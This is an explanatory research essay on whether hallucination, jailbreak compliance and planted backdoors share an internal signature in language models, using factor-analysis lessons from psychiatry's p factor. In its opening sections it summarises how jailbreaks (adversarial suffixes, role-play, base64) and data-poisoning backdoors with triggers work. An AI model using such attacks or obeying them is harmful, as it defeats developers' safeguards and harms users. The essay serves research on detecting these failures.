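# Do Hallucination, Jailbreaks and Backdoors Share an Internal Signature in Language Models?

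## The three failures and what a common signature would mean

Large language models are neural networks that learn, from very large amounts of text, to predict the next word or piece of a word. Developers then train them further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. The models still fail in several ways, three of which each have their own research literature. In hallucination, a model states a falsehood as if it were fact. In jailbreak compliance, it helps with a request that its developers trained it to refuse, because a user worded the prompt to get around that training. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone planted during training and that a particular word or phrase can trigger.

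Researchers have caught all three failures with detectors that read the numbers inside a model while it runs. This suggests that the failures may have a common signature, meaning an internal pattern that accompanies several kinds of failure and isn't merely a result of how researchers put their data together. Psychiatrists have argued for years over a similar idea, the p factor, a single dimension that is supposed to be common to all mental disorders. Researchers need to state the hypothesis more exactly before they can test it in language models, because "common signature" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

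### The failures and their causes

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. In their opening example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 in May 2025 for one author's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not seen a given birthday often enough has nothing to infer it from. Kalai and colleagues derive a rough lower bound on the resulting errors. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. Later training ought to teach it to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for an abstention, so a model scores better by guessing.

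Missing knowledge is the standard explanation for hallucination, but it covers only some cases, because a model can also give a wrong answer when it has stored the right one. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) selected questions that a model had answered correctly in all six tries, then changed the prompt around each question. Across three models and two sets of questions, the new prompts led to wrong answers in 4% to 24% of cases. Error rates were highest when the prompt contained other questions with wrong answers, but a prompt that only asked for factual and precise answers still produced errors in 4% to 12% of cases.

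Whether an output counts as a hallucination also depends on the standard of truth. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the source, but one who works on general knowledge would not. Two hallucination detectors may therefore have been trained on labels that conflict for the same sentence.

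In its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack that the system's own user makes through the prompt to circumvent restrictions on the model's output. For example, a model may refuse to write a bomb-making tutorial but comply once the user appends a string of odd characters, which a search procedure has chosen because it makes the reply likely to begin with "Sure". Role-play, rare languages and encodings such as base64 can also work. The attack doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed afterwards). The model need not lack any knowledge, and the developer's worry is that it has too much. The failure is jailbreak compliance, which is distinct from the jailbreak itself. Many jailbreaks end in a refusal, so a detector that recognises attacks does not necessarily recognise compliance.

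A backdoor is trained into a model's weights. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) formally describes how. The attacker picks a trigger, which may be a word, a writing style or a sentence structure, inserts it into some inputs, pairs each one with the response the attacker wants, and mixes the pairs into the ordinary training data. The trained model responds normally to clean inputs and gives the attacker's response when the trigger is present. The attack can require little poisoned data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) wrote documents that began as ordinary text, continued with a trigger and ended in random tokens. With 250 such documents in the training data, every model they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, produced gibberish after the trigger, but with 100 the attack failed.

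Hallucination often comes from a gap in knowledge, a jailbreak from an adversarial prompt, and a backdoor from tampering with the training. The outputs are harder to tell apart. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and NIST notes that a backdoor of this kind works as a universal jailbreak. Someone who saw only the harmful answer could not tell whether an adversarial prompt or a poisoned training set had produced it.

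Hallucination, jailbreaks and backdoors could share a signature despite having different causes, just as very different infections can all cause fever. But because the causes differ, a common signature has to be established by measurement and can't be assumed just because all three count as misbehaviour.

### Reading a model from the inside

A language model cuts its input into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer does two things to them. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron then transforms each token's vector separately; the layer adds both results to the vector it received. Leaving out some rescaling, with h for the vector:

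h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h_next = h′ + MLP(h′).

An activation is the vector that a model computes at a given layer and token. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and each activation has 4,096 numbers, so a twenty-token prompt produces 640 activations, or about 2.6 million numbers. The model uses the last layer's activation to compute probabilities for the next token. To learn anything else from the activations, researchers have to find patterns in these numbers and work out what they correlate with.

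*Do I Know This Entity?* (2025) is a good introduction to the tools. In it, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues tested whether a model internally represents, before it answers, that it has facts about a name. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. The known and unknown names formed a contrast set, which is two groups of inputs compared to learn what differs inside the model. (To study a failure, the two groups are failing and normal inputs.) The researchers then recorded the activation at the last token of each name.

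The usual next step is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes an activation and predicts a property, such as whether a statement is false or a request is harmful. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers. Its weights form a direction, a vector in the space of activations along which the property varies. Researchers can also find a direction without training, by subtracting the average activation of the normal group from that of the failing group. If a property needs several directions, they span a subspace.

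Ferrando and colleagues took another route, the sparse autoencoder or SAE. This is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few components drawn from a very large dictionary:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, with nearly all of the a's at zero.

Each component is an SAE feature with its own direction d and strength a. The autoencoder learns from unlabelled text, without reference to the question a researcher later asks, so a feature that happens to fit that question is less suspect than a probe trained to fit it. The team found one feature that is active almost only on known names, such as "Michael Jordan", and another that is active almost only on unknown ones, such as "Michael Joordan". Both features behave this way in all four categories.

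These findings don't yet prove that the features affect behaviour, because a probe can detect information that the model never uses. To test for an effect, researchers use steering. They add a direction d to the activation h during a run, or remove it, and see whether behaviour changes. Adding it turns h into h + αd, where α sets the strength. The chat version of Gemma 2 declined to say when the player Wilson Brown was born, which was reasonable because Ferrando and colleagues had made him up. It gave a date, 1 August 1994, when they turned up the known-name feature. When they turned up the unknown-name feature, it declined to say where LeBron James was born. Over 100 questions about unknown entities, steering with the unknown-name feature raised refusals to close to 100%, whereas the known-name feature lowered them only slightly. The team repeated the procedure with ten random features for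 comparison. This control matters because the added vector was about twice as large as the activation, and a change that large may disturb a model whatever its direction.

The most common score for detectors is AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen failing case higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1. *Microsaccade Inspired Probing* (Melo, Abreu and Pasareanu, 2025) reports 1.000 on three kinds of jailbreak and 0.638 on science questions, using the same method on the same model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. On the science questions, then, the detector ranks about 64 pairs in 100 correctly. A value well below 0.5 also means that the detector is picking up a real difference, but it gives normal cases the higher scores. AUROC doesn't show why a detector separates the cases. A detector that had only learned to measure prompt length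 would score 1 on any dataset where every failing prompt was longer than every normal one.

### Four claims under one name

Someone who says that hallucination, jailbreak compliance and backdoor activation share an internal signature may mean any of the following.

1. The same method works on each failure. One recipe, applied afresh to each, yields three good detectors.
2. A trained detector transfers. A probe that has seen only one failure also catches the others, unchanged.
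3. The failures have a shared cause inside the model. One direction or subspace brings about all three, and steering along it moves all three.
4. Failure rates go together across models. Models that hallucinate more than others also give in to more jailbreaks and are easier to backdoor.

A toy model shows how little the first of these implies. Its activations have just three numbers, each with a little random noise. A hallucination adds 10 to the first number, a successful jailbreak adds 10 to the second and an active backdoor adds 10 to the third, and each number causes only its own failure. The recipe above, which subtracts the average of the normal cases from the average of the failing ones, finds the right direction for each failure, and each detector has an AUROC of practically 1. The same method therefore works on all three. But the first number contains only noise during a jailbreak,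 so the hallucination detector gets an AUROC of 0.5 when tested on jailbreaks. Subtracting 10 from the first number during a run stops the hallucinations but doesn't affect the jailbreaks or the backdoor. And if the developers of such models have separate teams working on the three problems, with separate budgets and varying luck, a model's rate of one failure won't predict its rate of another.

The toy model is oversimplified, but its first half is close to actual practice. In *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) use one detector design for all three failures and train a separate classifier for each.

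The other claims also do not imply one another. A probe can transfer between two failures that have different causes. Both failures might tend to occur in long, strangely worded prompts, for example, and a probe that responds to strange wording would then transfer without detecting the cause of either. Failure rates can be correlated even if the failures share nothing inside the models, since a developer that takes more care over one problem probably takes more care over the rest. One direction might also cause all three failures in every model while the rates stayed unrelated, if each developer had added different safeguards downstream of it.

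A shared cause is the most interesting of the four and takes the most work to show. *H-Neurons* (2025) attempts this for some of the failures. It studies a set of neurons, single units inside the layers, whose activity is associated with hallucination. The experimenters scaled the output of these neurons up and down and measured four behaviours: accepting a false premise (cats with feathers), adopting false statements from the prompt, abandoning a correct answer under challenge, and complying with harmful instructions. All four generally increased with the scaling factor. An intervention that affects more than one failure is the right kind of evidence for a shared cause, but the experiment did not test backdoors.

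However, a later study, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), points out that the original work tested whether its classifier transferred between datasets, but not whether searching each dataset separately finds the same neurons. These tests can give different results. A classifier may transfer by relying on a few neurons that the datasets share while ignoring hundreds that they don't. Conversely, a model may store the same information in several places, so two searches may find different neurons that serve the same function.

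### What gets correlated with what

All four claims are about things going together, and "together" needs a unit. In the study of language models there are three candidates.

The first is the prompt. Running two probes on the same thousand prompts gives each prompt two scores, which can then be correlated. A high correlation means that prompts that score high on the hallucination probe tend to score high on the jailbreak probe too.

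One can also compare the probes' directions directly, using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. *HARC* (2026) does this for harmfulness and refusal and finds that the two directions differ substantially in some layers, though one might expect them to match in a model that refuses harmful requests. In Llama-3.1-8B they diverge most in the late layers. The paper hypothesizes that certain jailbreaks exploit this gap by suppressing the refusal direction, whether or not the model still represents the request as harmful. Even a small cosine can be meaningful in a space this large. Two random directions among 4,096 dimensions have a cosine that typically differs from zero by only about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.2 is far beyond chance even though the angle is still 78 degrees. But real activations vary much more along some dimensions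 than along others, which can raise the cosine between directions that have no special connection.

It is tempting to treat score correlations and angles as two measures of one thing, and they are not. For two linear probes with directions u and v, the correlation of their scores is

u·Σv / √((u·Σu)(v·Σv)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, a table of how much each pair of their numbers varies together over the prompts in use. Only if the numbers all vary equally and independently does this reduce to the cosine. Take three prompts with the activations (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), one probe that reads the first number and another that reads the second. The directions are at right angles and the scores correlate perfectly. Choose other prompts and the correlation changes, while the angle stays put. A correlation over prompts is therefore partly a fact about the prompts.

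The last candidate is the model. Measure the rate of each failure in forty models, say, and correlate the rates over the forty.

The comparison with psychiatry is awkward here because a single prompt can seldom test for all three failures. In a psychiatric survey, every participant answers the same questions about low mood, worry, drinking and hearing voices, and the p factor came from correlations across participants' answers. But the question about Kalai's birthday contains no harmful request, and the request for a bomb tutorial has no factual answer to get wrong until the model complies. Neither can set off a backdoor unless somebody has planted one in that model and put the trigger in that prompt. Zhou and colleagues therefore use a separate collection of prompts for each failure, so a table showing every prompt's result on all three would be mostly empty.

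Researchers can fill the cells by running every probe on every prompt, since a hallucination probe will return a number even for a bomb request. But the table then holds detector scores, whereas a psychiatric table would hold symptoms. Researchers can also design prompts that test several failures at once, such as a harmful request with a trigger attached. In the backdoored Llama of Souly and colleagues, though, harmful compliance and backdoor activation coincide on such prompts because the experimenters trained the model that way.

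Models are the closer counterpart to patients, because one model can be tested for all three failures. Backdoors still fit badly, because a model that nobody has poisoned has no backdoor to activate. Researchers comparing models therefore have to poison each one in the same way and measure how well the attack works. This measures susceptibility rather than a symptom the model already had. A result across models also wouldn't settle the question across prompts, or vice versa. Fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones, yet any given typist makes more mistakes when typing faster. Similarly, hallucination and harmful compliance could rise together from prompt to prompt within every model and still be uncorrelated or negatively correlated across models.

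## How psychiatry derived a general factor from correlated symptoms

Psychiatric manuals list disorders separately, but people who have one disorder often have another, which psychiatrists call comorbidity. A recent paper, *On the psychometric properties and genomic etiology of the general factor* (Pettersson, 2025), reports that about half of the people who meet the criteria for one diagnosis also meet the criteria for another. People with one disorder are also more likely to have had, or to develop later, every other disorder, and their children are at higher risk of many different ones. The p factor, which Pettersson defends, is an attempt to account for these patterns with a general factor, a single unobserved variable that is supposed to explain the correlations among all the measures in a set.

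### From comorbidity to p

In *The General Factor of Psychopathology (p)*, Caspi, Houts and colleagues (2023) recount how they arrived at the idea. In 1995 they were working with the Dunedin study, which has followed a group of New Zealanders since birth and had just interviewed them at age 21. Comorbidity was very common in the data. Most researchers at the time treated it as a nuisance, and hundreds of publications either excluded patients with a second disorder or adjusted for it statistically. Excluding these patients left the least serious cases to study, because people with several disorders tend to be the most seriously ill. Caspi and colleagues decided to model the overlap instead. They found that ten common disorders fell into two correlated groups: internalizing disorders, such as depression and phobias, and externalizing disorders, such as conduct disorder and drug dependence.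 They also tested a single factor for all ten disorders and rejected it.

Caspi and colleagues returned to the question after the Dunedin study's age-38 interviews in 2011, adding a third group, thought disorders, which covers psychotic symptoms such as hearing voices. The three groups correlated at about 0.5 to 0.8, which made a common cause seem plausible. The team tried to place a general factor above the three groups, but the computation gave no usable solution. Meanwhile, another team published a bifactor model, in which every disorder depends directly on both a general factor and a narrower one. Caspi and colleagues fitted the same kind of model to two decades of Dunedin data and published it in *The p Factor* (2014). They chose the name p to echo g, the general intelligence factor, which psychologists had proposed because people who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do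 well on others.

The meaning of p is less settled. *All for One and One for All* (2018) describes it as a scale of severity with thought disorder at the extreme. By 2023, Caspi and colleagues put more weight on life histories. In the Dunedin data up to age 45, people with high p scores had fallen ill earlier, stayed ill longer and gone through more kinds of disorder. On this view, a survey of symptoms at one age only roughly approximates that history. They also propose that disordered thinking is at the core of p, including rumination, irrational fears and hostile readings of ambiguous situations as well as delusions. They concede that factor analysis can't establish this. It also can't distinguish a shared cause of the disorders from a shared consequence.

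*Defining the p-factor* (Southward, Cheavens and Coccaro, 2023) lists five theories of what the general factor, p, represents: a disposition to negative emotion, impulsive reactions to emotion, disordered thought, low cognitive functioning, and impairment in daily life. Researchers had mostly inferred these from which diagnoses depended most on p, but their studies did not all include the same diagnoses. Pettersson thinks the evidence leans towards impulsivity, or perhaps towards trouble adjusting one's self-control to the situation. The factor can be useful even without an agreed meaning. In Swedish data, it predicted later suicidal thoughts, criminal convictions and overdoses over and above the narrower factors.

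Neuroscientists have also looked for p in the brain, with mixed results. *Transdiagnostic neuroimaging markers of psychiatric risk*, a review by Vanes and Dolan (2021), reports that higher p scores were associated with smaller prefrontal regions in children aged 6 to 11, but with lower volume across the whole cortex in a mostly adolescent sample. One team linked p to the cerebellum in university students but could not reproduce this in the Dunedin participants at 45, although a finding about nerve fibres in the brainstem did replicate. Psychiatrists began with correlations among symptoms and then looked for an internal counterpart. Research on language models has mostly started with internal detectors and still has to show that the behaviours themselves are correlated.

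### Four factor models

A factor model explains the correlations among many measures by assuming that they depend on a few unobserved variables. The measures might be counts of symptoms in people, or failure rates in language models. Suppose each measure has been rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The one-factor model is then

xᵢ = λᵢg + eᵢ,

where xᵢ is the i-th measure, g is the general factor (also with variance 1) and eᵢ is everything else that affects the measure. The number λᵢ is the loading, the strength with which the measure depends on the factor. With a loading of 0.6, the factor accounts for 0.6² = 36% of the measure's variance. The model assumes that the e's have nothing to do with g or with each other, so two measures can correlate only through g, and their correlation is the product of their loadings, λᵢλⱼ.

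The correlated-factors model has no general factor. Each measure depends on the factor for its own group:

xᵢ = λᵢfₖ + eᵢ,

where fₖ might be internalizing for a depression scale and externalizing for an alcohol scale. The group factors can correlate, and φₖₗ denotes the correlation between groups k and l. Two measures from the same group then correlate at λᵢλⱼ, and two from different groups at λᵢλⱼφₖₗ.

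The higher-order model keeps this equation and adds another, which explains the group factors themselves:

fₖ = γₖg + dₖ.

Here γₖ is the loading of group factor k on g, and dₖ is the part of that factor that g does not explain. Two group factors now correlate only because both depend on g, so φₖₗ = γₖγₗ. The general factor affects depression only through internalizing.

In the bifactor model it does have a direct route:

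xᵢ = aᵢg + bᵢsₖ + eᵢ.

The narrow factors sₖ are uncorrelated with g and with one another. They often have the same names as the group factors f, which causes confusion because a narrow internalizing factor contains only what internalizing symptoms share after g is removed.

Putting the second higher-order equation into the first shows how the last two models are related:

xᵢ = λᵢγₖg + λᵢdₖ + eᵢ.

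This has the form of a bifactor model with a restriction. Within a group, the ratio of the general loading to the narrow loading is the same for every measure, because both contain the same λᵢ. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* (Kan, Psychogyiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) explains that the restriction comes from g acting through the group factors. If role-play jailbreaks depend twice as much on the general factor as on the part specific to jailbreaks, the restriction implies that jailbreaks ending in a string of odd characters do too, which may well be false. The restriction is also in doubt for intelligence tests, where *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model* cites evidence that violations of it help explain why bifactor models usually fit better than higher-order models.

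### How researchers measure fit

To fit a factor model, software searches for the loadings whose implied correlations come closest to the observed ones. *Measuring Model Fit* (Kenny, 2024) defines fit as the model's ability to reproduce the data. A close match means little if the model has enough adjustable values to match any data, so researchers also count degrees of freedom (df). For the models here, df is the number of observed correlations minus the number of loadings and factor correlations that the software can adjust.

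The basic measure of misfit is χ², which grows with the gap between implied and observed correlations and with the sample size. If the model is right, χ² should be about equal to df. Two common indices build on the excess. With N for the number of people (or language models) in the sample,

RMSEA = √((χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))),

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀),

where χ²₀ and df₀ belong to a baseline model in which no two measures correlate. (Negative differences count as zero.) RMSEA is thus the misfit per degree of freedom, and lower is better. CFI is the share of the baseline's misfit that the model removes, so 1 is best. For example, *Development and initial psychometric evaluation of the LA-Mental Health Scale* reports a model with four correlated factors for 308 working adults. Its χ² was 1126.83 with 399 degrees of freedom, which gives √(727.83 / (399 × 307)) = 0.077. Its CFI was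 0.923. By the cut-offs that Caspi and colleagues use, a CFI above 0.90 is good, an RMSEA below 0.05 is close and one below 0.08 is reasonable.

Caspi and colleagues tested all four models this way on a second cohort, using 12 symptom scales and data from about 2,000 British twins assessed at 18. All 66 correlations between the scales were positive, ranging from 0.04 to 0.50.

| Factor model | Adjustable loadings and factor correlations | df | CFI | RMSEA |
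|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-factor | 12 | 54 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Correlated-factors | 15 | 51 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| Higher-order | 15 | 51 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| Bifactor | 24 | 42 | 0.94 | 0.04 |

The one-factor model fits poorly, so positive correlations among all the scales aren't enough to show that a single factor explains them. The bifactor model fits best, but it has nine more parameters, and critics argue that it tends to overfit. Caspi and colleagues attach little importance to which model fits best. The p scores from the one-factor, higher-order and standard bifactor models correlated at 0.98 or more, so the twins ranked in nearly the same order under all three. Scores from two bifactor variants that gave more weight to externalizing symptoms had lower correlations with the others, down to 0.69. In every bifactor version, p explained only 48% to 61% of the variance that the scales shared,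 far below the 85% that would justify treating them as measures of one thing.

The correlated-factors model, which has no general factor, and the higher-order model, which has one, fit the data exactly equally well. Both also have an AIC of 85,787.17. The fit is identical because of the models' algebra, and it would have been identical with almost any data.

### Why three failures are too few

Suppose researchers test a large number of language models for three things: how often each one hallucinates, how often it complies with jailbreaks, and how often a standard poisoning attack on it succeeds. Suppose also that hallucination and jailbreak compliance correlate at 0.48 across the models, hallucination and backdoor success at 0.42, and jailbreak compliance and backdoor success at 0.56. These invented figures look like good news for a general factor. In the one-factor model each correlation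 is a product of two loadings, so with H, J and B for the three failures,

λ_H λ_J = 0.48, λ_H λ_B = 0.42, λ_J λ_B = 0.56.

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves only the hallucination loading:

λ_H² = 0.48 × 0.42 / 0.56 = 0.36, so λ_H = 0.6.

The other loadings are then λ_J = 0.48 / 0.6 = 0.8 and λ_B = 0.42 / 0.6 = 0.7. (All three could also be negative, which would only reverse the scale of g.) The loadings are large and reproduce the correlations exactly, so the CFI is 1. The RMSEA is zero divided by zero, which software usually reports as 0, a perfect fit.

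None of this is evidence for a general factor, because three correlations determine three loadings and leave no degrees of freedom to test the fit. Had the correlations been 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the loadings would have been about 0.39, 0.52 and 0.77, and the fit would again have been perfect. Statisticians call such a model just-identified, and the textbook chapter *Measures of Model Fit* describes evaluating its fit as uninformative. With only two kinds of failure, the data would not even determine the loadings, since a single correlation of 0.48 could come from loadings of 0.6 and 0.8, 0.5 and 0.96, or any other pair with the same product.

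Some sets of three correlations rule out the one-factor model. The product of all three is λ_H²λ_J²λ_B², which cannot be negative. If jailbreak compliance and backdoor success correlated at −0.56 and the other two correlations stayed the same, λ_H² would have to be −0.36, which is impossible for a real loading. Language models could produce such data, for instance if the training that made them resist jailbreaks also made them learn a planted trigger faster. If two correlations were negative, the product would be positive and the model would fit, but one failure's loading would have the opposite sign from the other two. The factor would then make some failures more common and another rarer, so it would not be a general tendency to fail. Correlations of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3 also rule out the model, because the measure involved in both 0.7 correlations would need a loading of 1.28, and the factor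 would have to explain 163% of its variance. Data can therefore refute a general factor for three failures, but the test is weak, because most sets of moderate positive correlations pass it.

The same algebra explains the tie in the twin data. With three group factors, the higher-order model replaces three correlations, φ, with three loadings, γ. Externalizing, internalizing and thought disorders loaded on p at 0.61, 0.88 and 0.79. Multiplying 0.61 by 0.79 gives 0.48, the correlation between externalizing and thought disorders that Caspi and colleagues had already found without a general factor. The higher-order model restates the three correlations, so it must fit exactly as well as a model that estimates them directly.

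Researchers can gain a degree of freedom by adding a restriction, but it tests only that restriction. *Looking beyond seeing*, a study of visual-spatial ability with three group factors, had this problem and required two of the group factors to have equal leftover variance (the variance of dₖ in the equations above). That raised the degrees of freedom from 11 to 12 without making the fit significantly worse. The result supports the equality of the two variances, but it is not evidence for or against a general factor.

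### What more failures and more datasets would add

Adding a fourth type of failure makes the single-factor model testable. Suppose researchers also measure how often each language model abandons a correct answer when a user challenges it, one of the behaviours in the *H-Neurons* experiment. If this correlates with hallucination at 0.30, and hallucination has a loading of 0.6, the new measure's loading has to be 0.30 / 0.6 = 0.5. The single-factor model then predicts that the new measure correlates with jailbreak compliance at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and with backdoor success at 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. If the observed values are 0.10 and 0.35, a single factor can't account for all six correlations. With six correlations and four loadings, the model has two degrees of freedom, one for each prediction.

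With k failures, there are k(k − 1)/2 correlations and k loadings, which leaves k(k − 3)/2 degrees of freedom. That is zero for three failures, two for four, five for five and nine for six. The same count applies to a higher-order factor over k groups, and published studies show that with four or more groups, such a factor can fit worse than correlated groups. In the mental health scale with four groups, adding the higher-order factor raised the degrees of freedom from 399 to 401 and left the CFI at 0.923, so the factor passed this test. With the four groups of a standard adult intelligence test, *Confirmatory Factor Analysis of WAIS-IV in a Clinical Sample* found that the higher-order model fitted significantly worse than four correlated factors. The result in *Social Emotional Learning Competencies in Belize Children* is harder to judge. Six groups gave nine extra degrees of freedom, and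 χ² rose by about 181, far more than chance would explain, but the CFI fell only from 0.951 to 0.943. One factor did not fully explain the correlations among the six competencies, though it came fairly close.

The choice of extra failures also affects what the general factor means. If four of six failures are varieties of false statement, the factor will mostly reflect falsehood. *Psychometric properties of hierarchical psychiatric symptoms on the general population* describes a similar problem with psychiatric questionnaires. Every questionnaire loaded fairly highly on the general factor, but the items on intrusive thoughts and depression loaded highest, and the researchers warn that they may have extracted something narrower than p. Researchers can check for this problem by leaving out each measure in turn and seeing whether the loadings of the rest change. Pettersson did this in ten psychiatric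 datasets and found the patterns of loadings almost unchanged, with similarity scores of 0.97 or higher on a scale where 1 is identical. An earlier test by other researchers, in a single sample of children, had given scores as low as 0.11. If a general factor for language models disappeared when researchers dropped the jailbreak data, it would have reflected jailbreaks rather than failures in general.

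Using several datasets for each failure also lets researchers separate the quirks of each dataset from the failure itself. Suppose each failure has three datasets, each with a loading of 0.8 on the factor for its own failure, and those factors correlate at 0.48, 0.42 and 0.56 as before. Two hallucination datasets then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, but a hallucination dataset and a jailbreak dataset correlate at only 0.64 × 0.48 = 0.31. Someone with a single dataset for each failure would find 0.31 and underestimate the 0.48 correlation between the failures. Having three datasets per failure also makes it possible to reject the one-factor model, which cannot produce correlations of 0.64 within every failure and about 0.3 between failures.

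But the extra datasets don't test the general factor. Nine datasets have 36 correlations. The correlated-factors model has nine loadings and three factor correlations, and the higher-order model has nine loadings and three more, so both have 24 degrees of freedom. A study could therefore report an excellent CFI for a higher-order factor of failure even if the good fit came entirely from grouping the datasets by failure. A bifactor model doesn't solve this problem, because it contains the higher-order model as a special case and so fits at least as well whether or not a general factor exists. Comparing the two only tests whether the loadings keep the fixed ratio described above. In a bifactor model with two datasets per failure, the correlations determine only the product of each failure's two narrow loadings, not their separate values. *Exact Exploratory Bi-factor Analysis* (2024) works out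 further conditions for a unique solution when the narrow factors are allowed to correlate.

Model fit can't confirm a general factor from hallucination, jailbreak compliance and backdoor success alone, however many datasets measure each one. A study would need at least four distinct types of failure, preferably with three datasets for each. Even then, a good fit would show only that one factor is enough to describe the correlations, since other mechanisms can produce the same pattern.

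It would also need many language models. Jones (2024), in *Evaluating fit in SEM (esp Mplus)*, cautions against relying on RMSEA when the sample is small or the degrees of freedom are few, and a study of four failures in forty language models would have both problems. If the true correlation between jailbreak compliance and abandoning correct answers were 0.40, as the one-factor model predicted, chance could put the observed correlation anywhere from about 0.10 to 0.63 in a sample of forty. The observed 0.10, which seemed to refute the one-factor model, would then be barely compatible with it. This range assumes the forty language models are independent, but many language models are variants of one another.

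## Why a general factor can be an artifact

A general factor can fit well, even with many measures and many people, when no general cause produced the data. Critics of p have found several ways this can happen, and its defenders have replied to most of them. Anyone looking for a general factor of failure in language models would use the same statistical models and could be misled in the same ways.

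### Bifactor models fit too easily

*Are Fit Indices Used to Test Psychopathology Structure Biased?* (Greene, Eaton and colleagues, 2019) counted 56 studies, published from 2010 to October 2017, that compared a bifactor model of mental disorders with a correlated-factors model. The bifactor model had the better fit in 95% of them. Greene and colleagues suspected that it would often fit better even when it was wrong, so they simulated data on 11 disorders from a model with three correlated factors (distress, fear and externalizing) and no general factor. They then fitted both models to the data, in 180 conditions with samples of 500 to 40,000 simulated people.

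In the simplest condition, the bifactor model reproduced the correlations perfectly because, with three groups, it contains the correlated-factors model as a special case. CFI and RMSEA therefore mostly produced ties. The right model scored better only on indices that penalize each adjustable parameter heavily enough. AIC adds 2 points per parameter and BIC adds the logarithm of the sample size, and lower totals are better. With 11 measures, the bifactor model has 22 loadings, while the correlated-factors model has 11 loadings and three correlations. The eight extra parameters add 16 points to AIC and, with 1,000 people, 8 × 6.91 = 55 points to BIC. Greene and colleagues found exactly these differences, so the wrong model scored worse only because of the penalty.

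The results were worse when the simulated data contained a small irregularity that neither fitted model allowed for. In one set of conditions, panic disorder belonged to the fear factor but also loaded slightly on the distress factor. With continuous symptom counts, CFI, RMSEA and two similar indices never favoured the correct model, even when the extra loading was only 0.1. About two thirds of the comparisons using these indices favoured the bifactor model, and the rest were ties. BIC did much better, but it also favoured the wrong model when the sample was very large and the extra loading was 0.3 or more.

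The bifactor model fits better here because it gives panic disorder two loadings instead of one. Panic's extra dependence on distress raises its correlations with depression and other distress disorders. In the correlated-factors model, raising panic's single loading to match these correlations would also raise its correlations with phobias. In the bifactor model, the software can raise panic's general loading and lower its narrow one, which strengthens its correlations outside the fear group and leaves those inside it about the same. Murray and Johnson had found a similar bias in 2013, in simulations of intelligence tests with irregularities of 0.1 to 0.2. Real data are likely to contain many irregularities of this size.

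Extra parameters are only part of the explanation, because two models with the same number of parameters can differ in fitting propensity, a model's capacity to fit whatever data it is given. Researchers measure it by generating many datasets at random from all possible ones, fitting each model to all of them and recording how often it fits well, as Suh, Bonifay and Cai (2025) describe in *Random Item Response Data Generation Using a Limited-Information Approach*. Bonifay and Cai did this in 2017 with 1,000 random datasets and five models of test answers. Four of the models had 20 parameters each, and two of these, the bifactor model and an exploratory factor model, fitted the random data far better than the rest. The fifth model, which had only one dimension, fitted worst, although it had 21 parameters. AIC and BIC can't correct for these differences because they measure a model's complexity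 only by its number of parameters.

A model can also fit almost perfectly and still give results that make no sense. *What Accounts for the Factors of Psychopathology?* (Haywood, Baughman and colleagues, 2022) fitted a bifactor model to nine measures of symptoms and substance use in 400 people, with a CFI of 0.996 and an RMSEA of 0.029. But none of the loadings on the narrow internalizing factor was significant, and hostility lost its loading on the narrow externalizing factor. The leftover variance of somatization (distress about bodily symptoms) was negative, which is impossible because it implies that the factors explained more than 100% of the variation in somatization. When the team allowed the narrow factors to correlate, the CFI rose to 0.997 but the problems remained, so they abandoned the bifactor model.

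Southward and colleagues' test of five theories of p, which used 34 measures from 1,833 adults, is more reassuring. The one-factor model had a CFI of 0.857, below the usual cut-off of 0.90, and the bifactor model reached 0.921 with 34 more loadings. None of the results looked impossible. The general factor was also almost the same in both models: its loadings differed by 5% on average, and in the bifactor model it explained 92% of the measures' shared variance. The better fit came from the narrow factors, so it adds little evidence for p.

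In response to the 2019 simulations, Bader and Moshagen argued that the fit indices were not biased, because the bifactor model really was closer to the data once the data contained irregularities. Greene, Eaton and colleagues (2022), in *Model Fit Is a Fallible Indicator of Model Quality*, accept the mathematics but reject the conclusion. They note that an exploratory model with ten factors for the 11 disorders would be even closer to the data and would explain nothing. Both sides can be right, because a model with a general factor can fit the data closely even if no general factor produced them.

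### The general factor without the bifactor model

Caspi and colleagues instead say that researchers conflated p, an idea about what mental disorders have in common, with the bifactor model, one way of estimating it. If the bifactor model is too flexible, researchers can estimate p another way. The twins' p scores were nearly the same without the bifactor model, so the scores don't depend on overfitting.

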